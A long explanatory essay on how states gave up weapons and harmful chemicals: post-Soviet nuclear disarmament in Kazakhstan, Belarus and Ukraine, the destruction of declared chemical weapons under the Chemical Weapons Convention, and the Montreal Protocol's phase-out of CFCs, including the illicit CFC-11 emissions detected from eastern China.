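Kazakhstan gave up its warheads sooner than Ukraine and with less argument. About 1,040 of them were on 104 SS-18s, the heaviest missiles in the Soviet arsenal, and the rest were for cruise missiles carried by bombers. Kazakhstan had mined uranium for the Soviet programme and had plants that made nuclear fuel, so in that respect it was better placed than Ukraine.

Kazakhstan also had the Semipalatinsk test site, where Soviet scientists set off 456 nuclear explosions between 1949 and 1989, more than a hundred of them above ground. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from an underground test. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov went on television to call for a protest, and the movement that grew out of it, Nevada-Semipalatinsk, collected more than a million signatures against testing. The Soviet government cancelled many of that year's planned tests and held its last test at the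 site in October. Nazarbayev closed the site by decree on 29 August 1991, days after the Moscow coup collapsed.

Kazakhstan's anti-nuclear movement had campaigned against the tests, but that did not settle what to do with the missiles. In early 1992 President Nazarbayev talked of keeping them for a while. Kazakh officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had exploded bombs on their soil before 1967, the NPT's cut-off date for counting as a nuclear power. But Nazarbayev could not launch the missiles, and he needed foreign oil companies to invest. Ethnic Russians made up more than a third of the population, many of them near the long Russian border, so a quarrel with Moscow would have been dangerous.

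Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, chose to stay close to Russia. On 15 May 1992, eight days before the Lisbon signing, Kazakhstan joined Russia and several other former Soviet republics in a mutual defense treaty. Kazakhstan thus had a promise of military help from the country that was taking its warheads, while Ukraine wanted protection against that country. Robin Möser, writing in Pifer and colleagues, highlights Budjeryn's point that how readily each government gave up its weapons depended heavily on its relations with Russia. Kazakhstan joined the NPT in February 1994. That autumn, the United States flew a store of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in Project Sapphire.

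Belarus had only 81 single-warhead missiles, all on mobile launchers, and had suffered some of the worst fallout from Chernobyl. It gave up the missiles without asking for much in return, though its president, Alexander Lukashenko, delayed the removal of the last ones in protest at NATO's plans to expand.

### What happened to the promises

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and then stirred up fighting in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum. The American and British foreign ministers met in Paris on 5 March 2014, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not attend despite being in the city. He has since maintained that Russia promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the memorandum contains other commitments. Ukraine did not register the memorandum with the United Nations until October 2014, almost twenty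 years after signing it. In February 2022 Russia invaded the whole country.

Members of the Rada proposed leaving the NPT within weeks of the seizure of Crimea. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite a survey from later in 2014 in which 49.3 per cent of Ukrainians wanted nuclear weapons again, up from a previous high of 33 per cent in 1994. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference on 19 February 2022, five days before the invasion, that if consultations failed again Ukraine would be entitled to doubt everything it had agreed in 1994. In October 2024 he said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or membership of an alliance such as NATO, then explained that he was choosing NATO. For the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary that December, his foreign ministry called it a monument to short-sightedness. A year later Zelensky offered to give up Ukraine's bid to join NATO in return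 for binding guarantees from the United States and European countries. Most of these statements invoke 1994 to argue for stronger guarantees rather than nuclear weapons.

Russia and Belarus say that nuclear weapons have returned to Belarus. Belarus dropped the pledge to be nuclear-free from its constitution in a referendum in February 2022. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced in March 2023 that he would station tactical nuclear weapons there, and said that June that the first had arrived. He said Russia would keep control of them. If these statements are true, Belarus is roughly where it was in 1991, with warheads on its land that Moscow can launch, although its government invited them this time. Russia did not have to rebuild a lost capability, because it had never given up the warheads or the factories that make them.

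### Did disarming cost Ukraine its security?

Many Ukrainians now believe that their country gave away the world's third-largest arsenal for nothing and was invaded as a result. Budjeryn still thinks that disarming was right, and blames the United States and Britain for giving the memorandum so little weight after 2014. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that the weapons could not have deterred anyone because Moscow held launch authority. That was true in 1992, but Ukraine could probably have acquired launch authority within 18 months. Ukraine did not yet have a working deterrent, but it gave up a real chance of having one.

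Nobody can know what would have happened if Ukraine had kept the warheads. Pifer argues that it would have lost Western aid, loans and its partnerships with the United States and NATO in the middle of an economic collapse. He also admits that the outcome might have been different if leaders in Kyiv had seriously expected Russia to invade. They had some warning, since Russia's parliament declared the 1954 transfer of Crimea to Ukraine illegal on 21 May 1992, two days before the Lisbon signing. But Ukrainian officials seem to have expected years of pressure over Crimea rather than a war for the whole country.

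The effect on other countries is also uncertain. Robert Einhorn, a former American arms-control official, said governments would be less likely to accept weak assurances in place of nuclear weapons, Exchange Monitor reported. Budjeryn agrees, and asks what anyone could now promise North Korea. Nicholas Miller is less worried in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024). He notes that America's allies have doubted its protection since the early Cold War, and that Washington has mostly kept them from building bombs through pressure and reassurance. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023), only ten of the more than thirty countries that started weapons programmes got the bomb.

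Ukraine's experience should do more to discourage countries that already have nuclear weapons from giving them up for a promise than to lead many new countries to build them. South Africa and Kazakhstan also disarmed, and nobody has invaded either of them. Unlike them, Ukraine had a territorial dispute with Russia, which received its warheads and was one of the countries that promised to leave it alone. The parts of the deal that could be delivered within a few years, such as the reactor fuel, were much safer for Ukraine to rely on than an open-ended promise of good behaviour. Ukraine had given up its last warhead by 1996 and its last strategic missiles and bombers by 2001, so it had nothing left to withhold when Russia broke that promise.

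## How were the world's declared chemical weapons destroyed?

Countries destroyed nearly all of their declared chemical weapons in purpose-built plants on their own territory. They could not send the weapons to another country, as Ukraine and Kazakhstan sent their nuclear warheads to Russia, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to transfer chemical weapons. The last of the declared stock was destroyed in 2023.

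### Why the 1925 ban left the stockpiles alone

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, a response to the gas attacks of the First World War, prohibited the use of poison gas in war but did not limit making or storing it. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others joined on condition that they could retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first, which gave them a lawful reason to keep a supply. The protocol also did not provide for inspections.

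The weapons became much deadlier under this rule. In the 1930s German chemists discovered tabun and sarin, the first nerve agents, which kill by blocking an enzyme that muscles need in order to relax. British work in the 1950s led to VX, a nerve agent that can stay on the ground for days. Some countries also broke the ban on use. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Iraq gassed Iranians in the 1980s, although both countries had already accepted the protocol.

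### What the convention added

Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. The treaty, according to its preamble, complements the Geneva Protocol. Under Article I, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, members promise "never under any circumstances" to make or keep chemical weapons. This wording closed the old exception for retaliation.

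Article III gives each new member 30 days to declare its chemical weapons. The rules on the *Order of destruction* divide the weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on the most dangerous listed chemicals, including the nerve agents and mustard gas, which burns skin and lungs. Category 2 covers weapons based on any other chemical, and category 3 covers unfilled munitions and specialised equipment. A member had to start destroying category 1 weapons within two years and finish within ten, with milestones of 1 per cent after three years, 20 per cent after five and 45 per cent after seven. The schedule followed a principle the drafters called "levelling out", under which rivals' stocks would shrink in step so that neither side felt exposed halfway through.

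Article V gave members one year to start destroying their weapons factories and ten years to finish. Some got permission to convert a factory to peaceful use instead, and inspectors still visit those sites. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), they had recently visited one in Russia and one in Iraq.

Civilian factories also need monitoring because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains the weapons agents and their closest ingredients, and schedule 3 contains substances that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. In 2025 the inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. Of these, 11 were at schedule 1 sites and 130 were at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals but might be able to switch to listed ones.

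If a treaty member suspects another of cheating, it can ask for a challenge inspection at any site. Inspectors can go in at 12 hours' notice, and the suspected state cannot refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The 41-country Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector, called challenge inspections the most significant provision in the treaty, but no state has ever requested one. The accuser would have to show its evidence and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

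Governments have preferred a gentler procedure under Article IX, in which one member asks another to explain its conduct. Five European states did this in early 2026 over the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, as Ukraine (2026) noted in a statement to the council. The inspectorate cannot act in the governments' place. Fernando Arias, then its director-general, told the council that he had no authority to respond on his own initiative to alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war.

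### Two ways to destroy a shell

Chemical weapons are harder to destroy than to make. A factory fills clean, empty casings, but a destruction plant has to open old ones that may leak, and many of them hold the poison next to an explosive charge.

The US Army's first choice was incineration, which it used to destroy the stocks at five of its nine storage sites. Workers brought the munitions from their bunkers in sealed containers. Behind blast-proof walls, remotely controlled machines removed the explosives and drained the liquid agent into a tank. With rockets, the machines instead punched holes in them, drained them and chopped them up. The parts went to separate furnaces. One burned the agent at well over 1,000 degrees Celsius, another burned the explosives, and another heated the empty casings until no agent remained. The exhaust passed through an afterburner, which destroyed whatever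 had survived the furnaces, and then through scrubbers that washed out acidic gases. The process left salts, ash and scrap metal.

In chemical neutralisation, operators drain the munition and stir the agent in a tank with hot water if it is mustard, or with hot water and sodium hydroxide if it is a nerve agent. The reaction, called hydrolysis, splits the molecule into much less poisonous pieces. Operators test each batch and release it only when the remaining agent falls below a set limit. The process leaves a larger volume of contaminated liquid, which also needs treatment. At Pueblo in Colorado, microbes digested the mustard waste. Other American sites sent theirs to commercial waste plants, while Russia, which relied mainly on neutralisation, set some of its waste in bitumen. The metal casings must also go through a furnace or a similar treatment.

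Both methods destroy the agent permanently, so a government that has burned its sarin has to make more to rearm. South Africa, by contrast, still had the uranium from its dismantled nuclear bombs.

People who lived near the American sites generally preferred neutralisation because they feared emissions from incinerators. Their campaigns and lawsuits helped persuade Congress in 1996 to make the Army look for alternatives to incineration, which delayed the plants at Pueblo and at Blue Grass in Kentucky for years. Congress had also barred the Army from moving the weapons across state lines, so it could not destroy them all at one plant. The work was also harder because some of the mustard had thickened with age into a sludge that would not drain.

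The work could be slow. The Blue Grass plant took four years to destroy about 500 tonnes of agent, according to the Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone*. The last rockets destroyed there held sarin, and the last munitions destroyed at Pueblo held mustard agent, as DW's *US destroys remaining chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) reported.

### The missed deadline and the bill

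Eight countries declared stockpiles: Russia, the United States, India, South Korea, Albania, Libya, Syria and Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts Russia's stockpile at roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States' at nearly 30,000. Together they made up more than nine-tenths of the 72,304 tonnes whose destruction the OPCW had verified by July 2023. Albania finished destroying its stockpile first, in 2007, and South Korea and India finished within the next two years.

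The convention allowed extensions of the ten-year limit, but none beyond April 2012. By then, the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stock and Russia about 60 per cent. Expecting this, the other members had agreed in late 2011, over Iran's objection, to let the late countries continue under closer reporting instead of treating them as violators. Iran's objection was reasonable, since two powerful states were breaking a rule that bound everyone. But both countries were still destroying weapons, and a finding of violation was unlikely to speed up the work. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, ahead of its revised deadline of 30 September.

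The American programme cost roughly 40 billion dollars, over twenty times what the Army had expected in the mid-1980s. Russia spent several billion dollars, part of which came from other governments. Cheaper labour and fewer lawsuits probably explain some of the difference, but years of high inflation make the Russian total hard to convert into dollars.

A smaller job remains in China, where Japan's army left chemical munitions, many of them buried, at the end of the Second World War. By 31 January 2026 Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, which left about 25,000. Arias insisted that nobody should call the period of destruction over until the rest were destroyed. Inspectors still visit sites in Belgium, France and Germany that hold old chemical munitions.

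### Did the owners give up anything they wanted?

One popular explanation for the treaty's success is that the weapons were not worth keeping. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and a change of wind can blow the gas back at the attacker. A nuclear-armed enemy could also retaliate with nuclear weapons. If so, the United States and Russia gave up weapons they never expected to use against each other.

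American officials have encouraged this view. The U.S. Department of War's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* calls the stockpile "obsolete", and Biden (2023) said in *Statement on Completing the Destruction of the United States Chemical Weapons Stockpile* that successive administrations had decided such weapons should never again be developed or deployed. Both statements come from the end of the process, when officials had no reason to admit to any sacrifice.

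In 1985, long before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, Congress ordered the Army to destroy its old stock. The order was part of a plan to replace the ageing shells with binary weapons, in which two less poisonous chemicals mix in flight to form a nerve agent. The government gave up the new weapons only around 1990, as the Cold War ended and the treaty came within reach. As in South Africa, the weapons seem to have lost their value only when the threat faded.

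The explanation also depends on who the enemy is. Iraq used gas against Iranian troops, who were often badly protected, and in 1988 against Kurdish civilians in Halabja. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government attacked the Damascus suburb of Ghouta with sarin in August 2013, killing an estimated 1,400 people. It joined the convention weeks later, under American and Russian pressure, to avoid air strikes (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*). Assad gave up his declared stock because keeping it had become dangerous, and he hid part of the programme. His government attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and used chlorine in Douma in 2018 (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

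By the UK government's count, international investigators had blamed the Syrian government for nine chemical attacks and the Islamic State group for four by March 2024. In January 2026 they also blamed the Syrian government for an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, in which a government helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system and injured 35 people. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it sinks into caves and cellars where explosives do less harm, and it can be used against people sheltering there without masks. It is also a common industrial chemical, so destroying declared weapons does not remove it.

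Four states remain outside the convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Egypt has long linked its membership to Israel's nuclear weapons, which suggests it values chemical weapons, or at least the option of having them, as a counterweight. North Korea is the hardest case for the argument that chemical weapons have little military value. Its likely opponents have good protective equipment and American nuclear backing, yet South Korea believes the North keeps thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. North Korea's generals may see civilians in Seoul, more than soldiers, as the targets.

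### Poisonings and tear gas

Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The attack led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, a local woman. Britain blames Russian operatives. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026) also cites the poisoning of Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

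In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from Navalny's body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists have been able to make it since the 1990s, when they hoped to turn it into a painkiller. It is more toxic than VX and is not on the treaty's schedules, but Arias replied that any toxic chemical used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. Murders like these take such tiny quantities that a state could destroy 40,000 tonnes under inspection and still keep the ability to carry them out in a single laboratory.

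The war in Ukraine is a better test of whether gas is useful on a battlefield. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Inspectors have confirmed that several samples from the Ukrainian front contained the tear gas CS. In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation which concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS grenade on its troops in September 2024. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that this was the first inquiry to connect the gas to Russian forces. Ukraine alleges 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care.

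Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Its envoy said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The OPCW's view that Ukraine handled the evidence to OPCW standards supports the report, but it is not an independent finding about who dropped the grenade.

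Russia allegedly uses the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches so that its forces can shoot them, according to Western intelligence findings cited in The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Even an irritant can be useful against a trained army in this way. Dutch military intelligence has tied at least three Ukrainian deaths to chemical weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*), and Italy (2025) told the other members that the agents include chloropicrin, a choking gas used in the First World War. However, nobody has produced good evidence of sarin or VX at the front. The argument that chemical weapons have little military value therefore still looks reasonable for the lethal agents that filled the superpowers' depots, at least between well-equipped armies, but it does not apply to irritants.

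Inspectors can name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria under a 2018 decision by the member states, but elsewhere, including Ukraine, the members would have to approve a similar system case by case. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new Syrian government has worked with the inspectors. In July 2026 the Executive Council restored the rights that Syria had lost in 2021, on a proposal sponsored by 66 countries (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026)). In August 2026 inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified since 2014, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)). In November 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify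 those responsible for the attacks in Ukraine as well.

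## How did the world stop producing CFCs?

Governments stopped CFC production mainly through the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that cut output in steps and penalised countries that stayed outside it. Governments owned the world's chemical weapons and could order their own officials to hand them over for destruction, but CFCs belonged to private companies and their customers, most of whom were happy with the product. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the protocol has no inspectors and does not oblige anyone to destroy the CFCs already inside fridges and insulating foam.

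### From fridges to the stratosphere

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which could poison people when they leaked. In 1928 a team under Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, developed CFCs as a safe replacement. They do not burn, and they react with almost nothing at ground level. Manufacturers used CFC-12 in fridges and car air conditioners and CFC-11 to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. Electronics firms later cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113. By the early 1970s more than half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 went into spray cans.

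In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so the gas eventually drifts into the stratosphere, which starts some 10 to 15 kilometres up. There, ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom off the molecule. The chlorine atom takes one of ozone's three oxygen atoms and forms chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. This matters because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer.

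The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Spray cans were easy to replace because manufacturers could switch to pumps, roll-ons or cheaper propellants such as butane. Pressure to restrict CFCs then eased. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had cut the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 peak.

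International talks stalled because each side wanted everyone else to copy what it had already done. The Americans and their allies proposed a ban on CFCs in aerosols. The European Community, whose companies exported much of their output, proposed a cap on production capacity. It had already adopted such a cap, set well above what its factories were making. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed its members to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

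Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their Halley station was thinning drastically every spring. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), nobody observed ozone below 220 Dobson units, the standard measure of its thickness, before 1979. The lowest reading was 194 units that year, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

Molina and Rowland had not predicted a hole over Antarctica. According to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, a ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert stable chlorine compounds into forms that spring sunlight can split, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone very quickly.

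Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole when negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987. Research aircraft were still flying into the hole to collect evidence. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintains in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left Antarctica out of their discussions and relied on the general theory of ozone depletion. That may be true of the formal talks, but the hole had been in the news for two years, and it is hard to believe that ministers had forgotten it.

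### The rules

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its cuts applied to each country's production and consumption, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet them by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead. The first timetable was modest, but the members soon tightened it.

| Meeting | CFC timetable for richer countries | CFC timetable for developing countries |
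|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, cut of 20 per cent in 1993 and 50 per cent in 1998 | Same steps, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End by 2010 |

Members could tighten the timetable quickly because adjustments, which speed up cuts to chemicals already listed, do not need ratification by national parliaments. An adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice. A qualified majority can adopt one over the objections of the rest, although members have so far decided by consensus. Adding a new chemical is harder because it needs an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

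Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person got the ten-year grace period, during which they could increase their use up to that level. These terms were meant to be fair to countries that had done little of the damage, but China and India refused to join until richer countries promised to pay the extra costs through a Multilateral Fund.

The protocol would take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. A company that had to cut its sales would therefore know that most of its competitors had to do the same. Enough countries ratified the protocol in time for it to take effect on 1 January 1989.

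Finally, members had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990 they could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them or import products from them that contained CFCs, such as fridges and car air conditioners. Members also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and dropped the idea because customs officers would have had no practical way to identify them. Non-members that could show they were meeting the targets were exempt from the restrictions.

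### How a trade ban can change the incentives

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. Governments are normally tempted to free-ride on protecting the ozone layer, because a country that keeps making CFCs still benefits when others stop. Under a trade ban, however, a country that stays out loses more trade as more countries join, so each government wants to do what most others are doing.

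Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 100 countries, and that giving up CFCs costs a country 10 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all 100 give them up, each gains 100 at a cost of 10, a net gain of 90. But each country's own decision to give them up costs it 10 and brings it only 1, a loss of 9 however many others do so, so no country gives them up.

Now suppose a country outside the treaty loses 0.5 in trade for each member. If *k* other countries have joined, an outsider receives *k* from their cuts and loses 0.5*k* in trade. If it joined, it would receive *k* + 1, pay 10 and lose no trade. Its net gain from joining is therefore 0.5*k* − 9, which is positive when *k* is more than 18.

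| Other countries already in | Gain from joining, no trade ban | Gain from joining, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −9 |
| 10 | −9 | −4 |
| 18 | −9 | 0 |
| 19 | −9 | 0.5 |
| 40 | −9 | 11 |
| 99 | −9 | 40.5 |

Two outcomes are now stable, one in which no country has joined and none wants to go first, and one in which every country has joined and none wants to leave. The trade ban alone does not move countries from the first outcome to the second, but a participation threshold can. If the treaty takes effect only when 20 countries have ratified it, the first 19 lose nothing while they wait. Once the twentieth ratifies, each member has 19 partners and does slightly better by staying than by leaving.

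The illustration leaves out that 20 members cutting off trade with 80 other countries would also suffer, so outsiders might doubt that they would do it. Barrett argues that members had their own reason to enforce the ban, because otherwise production would have moved to non-members and undone their cuts. This argument works better for CFCs than for trade in general, and the protocol's ban covered only CFCs and products connected with them.

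The United States does not fit the model very well. In the late 1980s, its government estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about 21 billion dollars and bring Americans over a trillion dollars in benefits, mostly from cancer deaths avoided, even if no other country acted. Barrett cites these figures himself. By these estimates, the United States had no reason to free-ride, so the trade rules mattered mainly for countries with less to gain or more to sell.

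It is hard to know how many countries joined because of the trade rules. South Korea, which exported fridges and cars and had started making its own CFCs, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the timetable to protect its exports. The money mattered more to China and India. Members rarely had to use the restrictions, which could mean that the threat worked or that most countries would have joined anyway. Barrett's argument seems most convincing as an explanation of why so few governments stayed out or left once the large economies had joined.

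### Did substitutes come first?

DuPont, the largest CFC maker, mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, although a popular story says the treaty was easy because the company already had a replacement to sell. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and in 1975 it had promised in newspaper advertisements to stop if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, but the likely candidates would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would have paid that voluntarily.

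In 1986 DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It still opposed ending production completely. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three American senators refusing their request that the company stop. Eleven days later an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were probably part of the reason. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

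In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasise DuPont's commercial motive. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, accounting for about 2 per cent of the company's revenue, and a ban would push customers towards more expensive products that few rivals could make. This helps to explain why DuPont preferred a treaty to an American law, which would have bound DuPont but not its European competitors. The motive explains less well why the company resisted a full phase-out until March 1988, six months after the protocol had guaranteed a market for substitutes.

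Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), argues that regulation came before substitutes, and Benedick also insists that the negotiators acted before replacements were available. The evidence supports them. Once companies knew that CFCs would be phased out, they found alternatives faster than they had thought possible. Parson gives much of the credit to panels of industry engineers that the protocol set up to report on what was feasible. Their first report, in 1989, made it easier for governments meeting in London the next year to agree on a full phase-out.

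Many of the replacements did not come from DuPont. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaners or changed their soldering so that the boards did not need cleaning. Greenpeace helped an East German manufacturer bring out a fridge cooled by propane and butane. Still, governments would probably not have set such early deadlines if every use had been as hard to replace as refrigeration. Experience with spray cans had shown that a large part of the market could do without CFCs almost at once, and the protocol exempted a few essential uses that could not, such as asthma inhalers.

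Two families of substitutes caused new problems. HCFCs contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, so members accepted them as a stopgap and then scheduled their phase-out too. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not harm ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs as well, and 164 had ratified it by September 2025, according to the WMO, the UN's weather agency. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The WMO expects the reduction to avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

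### What happened to production and the ozone layer

Governments reported making about a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s and almost none after 2010. Some production continued after the official deadlines. Russia, for instance, was due to stop in 1996 but kept its plants running until 2000. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought CFCs into the United States, where car owners still needed them for old air conditioners, and passed some of them off as recycled gas. In November 2026 Meg Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, told the members' meeting that members had phased out 99.5 per cent of all the listed ozone-depleting chemicals.

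The ozone layer responds much more slowly because CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere, CFC-12 lasts about a century, and old foam and equipment are still leaking. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole.

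The WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a joint scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if governments kept their current policies. NASA now gives the 2070s for the Antarctic, without explaining the later date. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research finding that space debris and leaks of feedstocks could delay global recovery by up to a decade. Feedstocks are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up to make other products, and the protocol does not count them as production because its drafters assumed very little would escape. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

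A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the effect of phasing out CFCs. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. Its maximum ozone loss of 36.7 million tonnes (WMO, 2026) was more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong polar vortex caused most of the difference. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have covered up to 3.5 million square kilometres more if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

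### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody seemed to be making CFC-11 again. Its concentration in the air had fallen at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, but then the decline slowed by about half. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

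The team had to rule out innocent explanations. Old buildings release CFC-11 when demolition crews break up their foam, but the increase was too large and too sudden for that. Changes in the winds that carry air in and out of the stratosphere could also have slowed the decline in CFC-11, and the team's models suggested they might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. Two other observations pointed to a real increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, so the extra gas was coming from the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants, which suggested it was arriving in air from eastern Asia.

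Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed down where the increase came from in 2019. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two island stations that receive air from the Chinese mainland. When a station recorded a spike, they used weather models to trace where the air had been. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The team found no sign of a comparable rise elsewhere within range of its stations, but they could not observe large parts of the world, including much of India, Africa and South America.

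The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found a likely use for the CFC-11. In July 2018 it announced that 18 of the 21 Chinese foam companies it had contacted admitted using the gas. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and some of them said it made better foam. China's government replied that its own inspections of more than a thousand firms had found only a few offenders, and it questioned whether the foam industry could have used so much. Because most of the gas stays inside the foam for decades, the protocol's technical panel thought that producers must have made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year to account for the emissions. That would be around 5 per cent of the world's CFC output in the late 1980s, even though production had officially ended.

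CFC-11 was easy to bring back because it is simple to make. Producers need only a small plant, carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, and chemical companies still use both chemicals legally for other purposes. A CFC-11 workshop may take weeks or months to set up, whereas South Africa's closed enrichment plant would have taken years to replace. Dismantling the old CFC factories had therefore left the materials and know-how needed to start again almost untouched. Law and the availability of substitutes had kept production down, but both failed where the banned gas was cheaper and local officials were not checking.

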